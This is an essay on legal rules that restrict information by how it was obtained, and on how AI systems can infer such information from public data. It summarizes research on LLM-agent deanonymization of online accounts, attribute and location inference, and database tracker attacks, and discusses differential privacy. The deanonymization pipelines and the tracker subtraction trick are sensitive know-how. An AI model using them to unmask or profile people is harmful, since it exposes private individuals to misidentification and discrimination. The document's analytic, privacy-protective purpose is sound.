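# Laws that restrict information by its source, and AI systems that infer it

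## What does it mean to police the source of information?

Many laws restrict what people may do with information based on how they got it. Insider trading law limits trading in shares on secret company news. Trade secret law protects confidential business knowledge such as formulas and manufacturing methods. Under either, one person may profit freely from a fact while another faces a lawsuit or prison for doing the same, because they learned it in different ways. Privacy law and parts of discrimination law also depend on where information came from, though less consistently. Legislators and judges developed these rules with people in mind, who mostly learned a well-kept secret only if somebody told them or they stole it. But an artificial intelligence (AI) system may infer the secret, meaning that it reaches a conclusion not stated in any of its inputs, and its operator may have been free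 to read all of those inputs.

### Three kinds of rule

A source rule is a rule whose application depends on how someone obtained information. School exams have such a rule. If one pupil correctly guesses this year's essay question after studying ten years of past papers, and another reads it off the teacher's desk, only the second has cheated, even though both enter the exam knowing the same thing.

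A content rule restricts a fact itself, however someone came to know it. If friends agree not to give away the ending of a film, someone who worked out the murderer in the first ten minutes must keep quiet, just like those who have seen the whole film.

A use rule restricts what people may do with information, whatever its source. A manager might learn that a job applicant is pregnant from the applicant, from a colleague or just by looking. In each case, the manager may congratulate her but may not reject her because she is pregnant.

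Real statutes often mix these three kinds of rule. The distinction matters here because a good guess affects each kind differently. The agreement about the film still binds someone who guesses cleverly, and the hiring rule still binds a manager who guessed the pregnancy, but a clever guess doesn't break the exam rule.

### A failed trial and a diagnosis

Suppose a publicly traded drug company has just learned that the trial of its most important drug failed, and nobody outside the company knows. Lawyers call a fact like this material nonpublic information (MNPI), which means unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. An investment fund runs an AI system that reads public records all day, and the system concludes from three pieces of evidence that the trial has failed. The company had edited the trial's entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public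 registry of clinical trials. It had taken down job postings for the sales staff it would need to launch the drug. Shipments of an ingredient from its overseas supplier had also declined.

Records of this kind are public but have gaps. Whoever is responsible for a registry entry must update it within 30 days of a change in recruitment status or completion dates, according to *Maintaining a Study on ClinicalTrials.gov*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco. Anyone who marks a trial "suspended", "terminated" or "withdrawn" must give the reason in the same update, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Changes from Current Practice* (2016). So a company that abandons a trial early cannot keep its stated reason off the registry for long. But a trial that runs to its planned end is marked "completed" whether it succeeds or fails.

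Watching for smaller edits is already a business. DataLookout's *We Can Now Show You Which Trials Are at Risk* (2026) advertises alerts for a primary completion date that slips by 30 days or more, a cut in the enrollment target, and a change to a primary endpoint, the main result by which researchers judge the drug. These changes are signs of trouble, but they don't show that a drug has failed, because trials run late for many ordinary reasons. For shipments, the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* opens cargo manifests to the public, including the general character of the goods, the number of packages and their weight. An importer can keep names and addresses confidential by filing a claim every two years, and a careful drug company probably would.

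The system also infers that a man has the disease under study, although he has never mentioned an illness. It combines the registry's list of clinics in the trial with what the man has posted publicly. On social media, under his own name, he shares photographs every fourth Tuesday from a town with one of those clinics, and he recently asked a public forum about ramps for his front steps.

Different bodies of law apply to the two conclusions. If the fund sells the company's shares because it believes the trial failed, insider trading law governs the sale. If a rival drug maker uses the same conclusion to drop a similar project and save years of spending, trade secret law applies, since knowing that an experiment failed can be valuable. Data protection law mostly doesn't cover the trial result, because the result concerns a company. The man's diagnosis, however, looks like personal data, which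 is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It also looks like sensitive data, the categories with extra legal protection, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. (The GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, calls them special categories.) But it is disputed whether a guess about him counts as his data at all. If an employer rejects him over the supposed disease, discrimination law applies as well. It may apply even if the employer's software used only the Tuesday trips, which would then be a proxy, meaning a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one.

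### Four routes to the same fact

The fund could have learned of the failed trial in at least four ways.

1. Someone tells the fund in breach of a duty. The company's statistician, who owes the company silence, passes the result to a friend who works there.
2. Someone copies it. An intruder takes the results file from the company's server and sells it to the fund.
3. The fund infers it with a tainted input, meaning an input that the law forbade it to obtain or to use for this purpose. A contractor leaks the confidential calendar of the trial's safety board. The calendar contains nothing about a failure, but it shows an emergency meeting two days before the registry edits, and that is enough.
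4. The fund makes a clean inference, one that draws only on inputs it was free to use.

In all four cases the fund holds the same belief and can place the same trade. The cases differ only in provenance, the record of where the information or conclusion came from.

Inference from tainted information is easy to mistake for honest work because much of it takes cleverness. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) was a printer who handled the announcements of five corporate takeover bids. The documents had blanks or false names in place of the companies' names. Chiarella deduced the target companies from other details, bought their shares, and made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. Nobody had given him the names, but he admitted on the stand that every clue came from confidential papers that customers had given his employer.

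The Court still reversed his conviction. It held that he owed no duty to the strangers who sold him their shares, and it left open whether he had defrauded the owners of the documents, because the trial judge had never put that theory to the jury. The U.S. Supreme Court settled that question in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), holding that a person who secretly trades on confidential information, in breach of a duty to its source, commits fraud. A printer who did the same thing after that decision would struggle to defend himself by arguing that he had only deduced the information.

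### Why lawmakers chose the source

One reason is that a source rule rewards research. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wanted to uphold Chiarella's conviction, began from the ordinary rule that neither side of an arm's-length deal has to tell the other what it knows. He wrote that this rule gives people an incentive for "hard work, careful analysis, and astute forecasting", and he would have suspended it only where the advantage came from something unlawful. In *O'Hagan*, the Supreme Court similarly reasoned that an investor who loses out to someone with misappropriated information suffers a disadvantage that "stems from contrivance, not luck", and that no amount of research or skill can overcome it. The argument assumes that research and skill do help in the ordinary case. It is doubtful how far they help a retired schoolteacher trading against a fund whose AI system reads every registry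 edit overnight.

The U.S. Supreme Court made a more concrete case for research in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding of America told Raymond Dirks, an insurance stock analyst, that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Dirks questioned employees in Los Angeles and talked openly about what he found, including to clients. Some of them sold their shares, including five investment advisers who sold more than $16 million of holdings. Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to under $15. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, censured Dirks for passing on inside information.

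The Court reversed. The employees who talked to Dirks wanted to expose a fraud and had breached no duty to shareholders, so there was no breach for which he could share liability. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion also warned that a ban on using whatever comes from an insider would inhibit market analysts, whose job is to "ferret out and analyze information". Powell conceded in a footnote that Dirks's own findings were so startling that their importance was obvious without analysis, but his concern applied to analysts in general.

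A source rule also leaves people free to use what they work out for themselves. If a content rule barred everyone from trading on the failure of the drug trial until the company announced it, an analyst who had worked it out at her desk would break the rule only if she was right, and she could not know that until the announcement. She would have to avoid trading on her best ideas in case they were true. Under a source rule, she can check in advance where her material came from. In *Dirks*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought it essential that people in the market have a guiding principle, and it quoted an SEC commissioner who wanted the law to focus on the conduct of insiders "rather than on policing information per se and its possession".

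Judges who disagreed about nearly everything else in these cases agreed that a trader may keep quiet about what he learned through diligence and honest means. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Chiarella*, accepted this even though he wanted a much broader prohibition than the majority's. He would have barred trading by anyone with access to confidential information that others could not legally get.

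Policing the source of information was attractive in practice because violations could be proved. A leak or a theft tends to leave evidence, such as a phone call, a missing file, or an employee who changed jobs. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), a US Supreme Court case, Harshaw Chemical had begun research on radiation-detecting crystals in 1949, when it could grow them to less than two inches. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Former Harshaw employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which opened in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Bicron's doing in eight months what had taken Harshaw seventeen years did not prove misappropriation, but it was evidence of it.

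Violations of source rules can still be hard to prove, though. *O'Hagan* quotes an appeals court's remark that it can be "almost impossible to prove" that a trader got information through a breach of duty, since often only the insider and the trader were present. The SEC therefore wrote a special rule for takeover bids, Rule 14e-3, under which prosecutors need not show a breach. It is still a source rule, because the trader must know, or have reason to know, that the information came directly or indirectly from the bidder, the target company or someone acting for one of them.

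Common sense often made these cases manageable, because an outsider who bet heavily and correctly just before a secret came out had probably heard about it. That inference is weaker if an AI system could have produced the same bet from public records, and it is weaker against guilty traders as well as innocent ones.

### Where the regimes part ways

Insider trading law and trade secret law deliberately allow people to infer restricted information from legitimate sources. Under what investment professionals call the mosaic theory, an analyst may trade on a conclusion she pieced together from public information and immaterial nonpublic information. Trade secret law forbids only improper means of acquiring a secret, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. *Kewanee* lists independent invention and reverse engineering (working backward from a finished product to the process behind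 it) among the fair and honest ways to discover one. The Court described the law's aims as maintaining commercial ethics and encouraging invention, and a rival that does its own work undermines neither. But a rival that looks only at what is visible may still break the law, since the same opinion names aerial reconnaissance as a possible improper means, alongside theft and wiretapping.

Privacy law also leaves much inference unregulated, though less deliberately. It mostly regulates the data that organizations collect from people and disclose to others. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that such protections depend on individuals' control over their own information, and that machine learning breaks this approach because it can make revealing predictions from innocuous data. The man with the Tuesday photographs, for example, chose to publish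 them and knew what was in them, but he had no practical way of knowing what they would reveal when combined with a list of clinics.

Several scholars would respond by moving privacy law toward rules about how data is used. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that the nature of a piece of data is not a useful basis for regulating it and that the law should focus on harm and risk. Aggarwal (2024), in *autonomy v autonomy in information*, suggests focusing on harmful uses, partly to preserve the benefits of inference, though she allows that this may suit some sectors better than others. Ohm (2021), in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of Solow-Niederman's article, notes that inference can be a harm and can also be science, and the pattern that exposes one man's illness might help a doctor catch another's early. The disagreement is over whether the man is wronged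 when a stranger's system infers his diagnosis and nobody ever acts on it, because a rule about harmful uses would not prevent that wrong.

Discrimination law forbids employers and others to base certain decisions on protected traits, and in some settings it also restricts neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group more than others. If an employer rejects an applicant because its software inferred his disease, showing that every input was public therefore does little to defend the decision.

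## What can current systems infer, and how often are they right?

The investment fund and the man with the Tuesday photographs are fictional, but researchers have measured how well AI systems do similar work. Most of the measurements concern people rather than companies. The most thorough recent ones test whether a system can identify the person behind an anonymous account.

### Naming anonymous accounts

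People who write online under a pseudonym usually rely on nobody taking the trouble to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested that assumption with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each person's posts, and the researchers had names, links and other direct identifiers removed. An agent, which is a model that can use tools such as web search, then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

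Researchers describe such results by their recall, the share of findable people whom the system names correctly (here 67%), and their precision, the share of its answers that are right (here 90%). Withholding low-confidence answers raises precision but lowers recall.

People who link to their own LinkedIn pages are not trying to stay anonymous, and the researchers concede that their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They therefore also tested the agent on people who had some expectation of anonymity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. By the researchers' own judgment, it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or abstained on the other 22. Nobody can fully verify the nine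 because the scientists' names are not public.

A larger experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model wrote a short biography from each account's posts. Software converted the biographies into lists of numbers, with similar biographies getting similar numbers, and picked the 100 closest to each LinkedIn profile. A model then chose the most likely match, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave the match a confidence level. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. Without the choosing and checking steps, it found 4.4%. An older statistical method, once used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

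Systems can match a person's accounts much more often when the person has written more. Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's Reddit posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of the people whose two accounts had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

The researchers acknowledge that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. AI systems can now do this work for less money. Source rules generally allowed investigators to do it, but its cost kept it rare.

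### Guessing traits and places

Identifying an account's owner is harder than guessing something about them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyzes a post that complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", crowds at the mall before the sunset prayer, and the price of tea. The writer also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The place names suggest Doha, Qatar, and the memory of school suggests an age of about 28 to 33. The age is less certain than the city because that range assumes the writer was 12 to 17 in 2010. A seven-year-old could also have watched after school, and would now be 23.

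Reported accuracy on such tasks is high. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues in which four cooperating agents extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. But accuracy depends a good deal on the rules of the test. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the model reads one author's Reddit comments and lists its top three guesses. If a scorer accepts any of the three, the model gets credit even when its first guess is wrong. *GraphProfiler* (2026) gives stricter instructions. The model must answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support a conclusion, and it may not guess from stereotypes.

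*InferPriv* (2026) sets a task closer to the case of the man with the Tuesday photographs. The model sees a single outgoing message and gets up to three guesses at a private fact about the writer, with no list of candidates. Identifying a practical request earns no credit, so a system reading the man's question about ramps would have to infer why he needs them.

Someone can infer a trait of a writer without reading the writer's text. While a language model reads, it stores a running record of what it has read as a large array of numbers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack that used only 0.174% of those numbers to estimate the ages of 300 synthetic authors. Its average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. That error is still large, and synthetic authors may follow clearer patterns than real ones.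 But any rule about who had access to which documents would be hard to apply to such an inference, because the attacker never saw the text.

In tests from 2025, AI models could not locate most photographs precisely from the image alone. *Street-Level Geolocalization Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports placing 23.2%, 17.1% and 24.3% of images within a kilometer on three standard collections. On Korean images without captions, *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found that the best model came within 100 meters for only 3.52%. Revealing captions helped greatly, and the leading models then placed more than 45% within a kilometer. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested 300 images and found average errors far above the median, because some guesses are very far off. For example, a model that recognizes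 Spanish colonial buildings may pick Lima when the answer is Madrid. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the figures probably understate what a current system can do.

There is less research on what AI systems can infer than the attention to AI and privacy would suggest. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading AI and security conferences. Less than 8% of the papers dealt with inference of personal traits, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of scattered public facts. Most of the rest dealt with models that memorize their training data, which is a different problem from inference because the model was given the memorized fact.

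### Older results that shaped the debate

Lawyers and philosophers who write about inference often have earlier studies in mind. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel built a statistical model from the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 88% for gay and straight men and 95% for Black and white Americans. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images such as chest X-rays. On the same pairwise measure, the models scored between 91% and 99% on X-rays. Radiologists cannot normally see race in X-rays, and the researchers could not determine what in the images revealed it.

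*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Human readers had also supplied the correct answers, so the study measured agreement with careful readers rather than with the users themselves.

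### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In one recent case outside privacy, the answer can be checked exactly. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) concerns a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. The standard relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Its designers set one coefficient of each curve by putting a starting number, the seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds, and the standard was published in 2000 without an explanation of where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found one that gave a curve only it knew how to break.

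The best available account of where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from was that of Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who recalled hashing a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Neither man could remember the wording. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence and had an answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock, not from a sentence.

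Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure as a program. When the generator is set to 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and produces 20-byte candidate seeds, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the curves in the standard. It is still odd that the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published.

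The finding also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after each, it would have had about a billion seeds to choose from, or 30 bits of freedom. The best-known proposal for how it might have planted a weakness needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many seeds.

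It is debatable how impressive the inference was. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says that the search took a lot of brute force and some cleverness in deciding what to try, and that searching for seeds is different from finding weaknesses in cryptography itself. That seems fair, but much useful inference consists of thinking of possibilities and checking them with little effort. A leak, which people usually suspect when a guess is correct, also seems to be ruled out here. Solinas had died in 2023 and what he remembered was wrong, so apparently nobody was left who could have told Claude the answer.

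### Can AI infer everything from everything?

Some scholars have concluded from results like these that legal categories such as "health data" are obsolete, because a system can infer anything sensitive from anything harmless. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) disputes the premise that AI can infer "everything from everything", and uses "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up on categories of data because of that belief. The paper cites, among other work, Solove's argument that the nature of data is a poor basis for regulation.

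They rely mainly on the idea of conceptual overfitting. Overfitting in machine learning ordinarily means that a model has learned accidents of its training data. Conceptual overfitting is a flaw in the design of the task, in which developers force a complex trait to fit data that represent it badly or have nothing to do with it. One of their examples is a 2017 study of depression, in which paid online workers filled in a clinical questionnaire and shared their Instagram photographs. The researchers trained a model to link the colors in the photographs to the questionnaire scores. A clinician diagnosing depression would also take a medical history, interview the patient and look for other causes. The researchers reported that they had found markers of depression, but the model had learned something about how colors relate to questionnaire answers.

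Errors become more likely when one inference rests on another, a practice Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. In one study they discuss, researchers inferred how a person was moving from a phone's motion sensor, then inferred an emotion from the movement. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time.

They argue that high accuracy doesn't prove a model works, because the score depends on the quality of the labels. They ask whether a model "works" if it predicts from a face, with 72% accuracy, whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican, and admit they cannot say what score would be high enough. They consider AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, an example of inference done properly because it learned from a database that more than 50,000 structural biologists had built up since 1971.

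The objection clearly applies to the Facebook study, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite as an example. Political orientation is hard to define, and a model of this kind learns from people who chose to state theirs but is then used on people who did not. The objection applies less to the X-ray study. Race is also a contested category, but the patients had reported their own, and the claim was only that a model could predict what they reported. The objection does not apply to the seeds at all, and it barely applies to the work on anonymous accounts or photographs, because who owns an account and where a picture was taken are matters of fact.

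Cruder models can be useful without explaining what they predict. An insurer that sets premiums by credit score, for example, needs only the correlation between poor credit and car crashes. But their usefulness supports a narrower claim than the nihilists need. A prediction that someone will score badly on a questionnaire may be worth money without being knowledge of an illness. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves accept that AI puts real pressure on rules about types of data. They want to add questions such as who receives the information and for what purpose, following Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its social setting.

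### When most of the flags are wrong

Even a well-designed test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a condition, and a system flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The system flags 90 of the 100 people who have the condition and 10% of the 9,900 who don't, which is 990 people. So 90 of its 1,080 flags are right, or 8.3%.

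If half of the 10,000 had the condition, the same system's flags would be right 90% of the time. The pairwise scores in the Facebook and X-ray studies are therefore, by themselves, of little use for predicting how often flags would be right in a search through a whole population. In a pairwise test, the judge sees one member of each group and already knows that one of the two belongs to the group being sought. If only 100 of the 10,000 have the condition, raising the specificity to 99% cuts the false alarms from 990 to 99, and nearly half of the flags are right.

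Lermen and colleagues take the problem seriously. Most accounts that an attacker tries to identify may have no match in the attacker's list at all, so they calculate precision as

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

where π is the share of accounts that do have a match. TPR is the share of those that the system matches correctly, and FMR the share that it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match for which it names somebody anyway. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their attack could find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

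The data are too limited to support that estimate. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the attack would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could give only one wrong name across the 999,900 accounts with no match. The test covered about 5,000 such accounts. Even with no errors on those 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 5,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, the attack would give about 600 wrong names in the million, and its precision would be below 2%. The results at ordinary base rates are much better supported, and they are still worrying.

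### Why a wrong inference can still harm

If an employer quietly screened out everyone the system flagged in the example of 10,000 people, eleven out of every twelve people it turned away would be healthy and would lose a job over a disease they never had. The 25 wrong answers in the Hacker News experiment would be a similar problem outside a laboratory, because each would attach a stranger's posts to a real person's name.

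The records behind a wrong inference are often accurate, which leaves the person affected with nothing to correct. Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026), in *From Defense to Advocacy*, argue that individuals can usually have wrong facts about themselves corrected but cannot challenge an interpretation of correct ones. They call this the accuracy trap. For example, a model may use an applicant's accurate shopping records to infer an illness the applicant doesn't have, and the applicant may never learn of the inference.

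The system's user cannot be relied on to notice wrong inferences. A fund that wrongly infers that a drug trial failed loses money when the company announces good results, so it has a strong reason to improve its model. An employer that rejects applicants because a system infers they are ill never finds out whether they were, so it doesn't learn of the system's mistakes.

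## Does withholding data stop a conclusion from being drawn?

One way to try to stop an employer's software from inferring an illness is to withhold records that reveal it. Census agencies have tried for decades to publish statistics without exposing the people behind them, and some AI developers now remove dangerous material from the text they use to train models. In both cases, it is much easier to withhold a fact than all the other information that implies it.

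### Subtracting one total from another

Database researchers call this the inference problem. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) describes it as the problem of preventing people from working out sensitive data by correlating harmless-looking statistics. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gives the example of an imaginary college with 12 people on its payroll, whose database reports salary totals for groups but never one person's salary. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. A colleague asks for the total of all 12 salaries, which is $194,000, and then for the total without female computer science professors, which is $179,000. Subtracting the second from the first gives Dodd's salary, $15,000.

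The usual fix was to refuse questions about very small groups. The database also had to refuse questions about very large groups, because subtracting the total for 11 people from the total for all 12 reveals the twelfth person's figure. Suppose it answers only questions about groups of two to ten people. The colleague now asks for the total for the five women, $90,000, and the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference is again $15,000.

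Denning and colleagues call a group that makes this possible a tracker, and they found a general kind that works against anyone in the database. At the college, the group "men" is a general tracker. The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, so the payroll is $194,000. The colleague asks for the total for everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and then for everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). The two totals add up to $209,000, which includes Dodd's salary twice and everyone else's once, so subtracting the payroll leaves her $15,000. The researchers concluded that almost all databases have a general tracker, and that severe limits on group size would make a database useless without making it secure.

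The colleague was allowed to ask for each of these totals, so Dodd's salary was inferred using only permitted information. Someone who applied a source rule to each answer separately would find no violation.

A database could keep track of what people have already asked. One control that Denning and Schlorer surveyed refuses any question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier one. It stops trackers, but a researcher who had asked for the total pay of all staff could then learn almost nothing else, including the total for men. Another control, the "audit expert", records every question and refuses an answer that would let someone calculate an individual's exact figure, but it does not stop people from getting close to that figure.

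The alternative is to add noise, meaning small random errors, to the data or the answers. But if the database draws a new error each time, a user can repeat the question and average out the errors. Denning and Schlorer still thought that simple restrictions combined with noise would be secure enough for many purposes.

### Why a useful database always reveals something

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a much stricter goal, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) presents a proof, joint work with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this goal in general. In Dwork's example, people's exact heights are secret, but a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and somebody knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than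 the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but anyone who also has the database can calculate her height, whether or not she is in it.

The proof generalizes this trick. Suppose a database is about to publish a statistic whose last digit is 4, and an informant who knows this wants to pass on a secret digit, 7. He adds the two and announces only the last digit of the sum, which is 1. A listener who cannot predict the statistic learns nothing from the 1, because the secret could still be any digit. Once the database publishes the 4, she can work out that the secret is 7, the only digit that gives a sum ending in 1 when added to 4.

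Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, do this with long strings of digits. If the database adds noise, they use a method that recovers the same key from slightly different answers. Their argument requires the statistics to tell users something they could not have predicted, but statistics that didn't would be worthless. They therefore write that usefulness itself is the obstacle to preventing disclosure.

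They concede that their adversary is arguably contrived. Real informants rarely encode secrets in forthcoming statistics. But the remark about Gross's height requires no conspiracy, and the man with the Tuesday photographs is in much the same position as Gross. A list of clinics reveals something about him only to people who have seen his photographs, and the publisher cannot know who they are.

### What differential privacy promises

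Dwork's response was to replace the absolute goal with a relative one, called differential privacy. Whatever a database publishes should be almost as likely whether or not any one person's record is in it. Formally, a randomized procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

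The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. Suppose an insurer will reject a woman if a study publishes certain results, and that without her record the chance of those results is 10%. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so her record can raise the chance to at most about 11%. If ε is 1, the limit is about 27%. If ε is 3, e^ε is about 20, and multiplying 10% by 20 gives more than 100%, which sets no limit. But her 90% chance of avoiding rejection can also shrink by at most a factor of 20, to about 4.5%. Her record could therefore raise the chance of rejection to about 95.5%, so the promise gives her very little protection. Privacy losses also add up across studies, and ten studies at 0.1 each can reduce her privacy as much as one study at 1. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls the choice of ε "a social question".

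The standard method adds noise in proportion to the most one person's data can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at an ε of 0.1 the published count is off by 10 on average. A salary total needs much more noise, because one person can change it by a whole salary. If nobody earns over $25,000, the average error is $250,000, more than the imaginary college's entire payroll. For an employer with 10,000 staff on the same average pay, the same error is about 0.15% of the payroll. Differential privacy therefore makes the answers that would expose Dodd useless but leaves statistics about large groups nearly intact.

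Differential privacy deliberately limits only what a person's own record adds, not what others can infer about that person from everyone else's records. Dwork imagines a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, and the finding raises her insurance premiums but also leads her to join a program to quit. Her premiums would have risen even if she had never taken part, because the harm comes from the finding rather than her record.

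### Is a statistical inference a privacy violation?

This limit became a subject of public debate when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), the Bureau had found that its 2010 protections were roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. Bun and colleagues were responding to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues, who had used census data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the differentially private data as with the older data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

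Bun and colleagues replied that the result showed the system working as intended. The prediction rests on how surnames and neighborhoods relate to ethnicity across the population, and it changes if the person moves across the country. They wrote that calling it a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes a similar objection to any test that compares what people could infer about someone before and after a data release. Such a test counts even the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a breach.

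The reply defends the Census Bureau persuasively, because the Bureau promised to protect people's answers and nobody recovered one. It is less helpful to a voter whose race somebody has correctly predicted. The prediction would change if she moved, but that doesn't help her much if she stays.

In June 2026 the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using statistical noise to protect privacy, according to Wang (2026), *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. An agency that can't add noise to a sensitive table has to publish it in less detail or withhold it. By August, officials had conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

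The dispute is harder when one person's record reveals a lot about another's. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016) combined differentially private answers about users of Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, with a user's social ties to infer her sensitive locations. They argued that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records and adds too little noise when records are related.

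Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments below their post that the method makes no such assumption. He wrote that its guarantee also holds for related records, but that it conceals only the data that each person contributes, not all the data about that person. Mittal gave the example of a person who withdraws from a genetic database while a close relative stays in. McSherry agreed that the relative's genome could still expose the person, and asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to keep their own genome secret.

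McSherry was right about the mathematics, but Mittal's practical complaint also holds. Engineers who apply differential privacy without asking which secrets they mean to protect may leave users with less privacy than they expect. The disagreement resembles the choice between a source rule and a content rule, because differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a conclusion, much as a source rule would, while Mittal wanted to protect the fact itself.

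Machine learning models raise the same issue, because they learn patterns from many people's records and apply them to individuals. *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models* describes a neural network trained on Texas hospital records in which some internal units tracked whether a patient was Hispanic. An attacker with 500 similar records could use those units to infer patients' ethnicity better than by guessing from the rest of their records. Training the model with differential privacy did not reduce the risk.

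### Facts left out of a language model's training

A language model can also recover a fact that nobody stated in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning models, which means training an existing model further on a special set of examples. In one of the paper's five tasks, each example gave the distance between a known city and a place identified only by a code number. When asked what the place was, the model could answer that it was Paris and could answer other questions about it. In another task, each example was a single coin flip, and the model could report whether the coin was biased. In a third, the examples gave only inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function, and the model could define the function and calculate its inverse.

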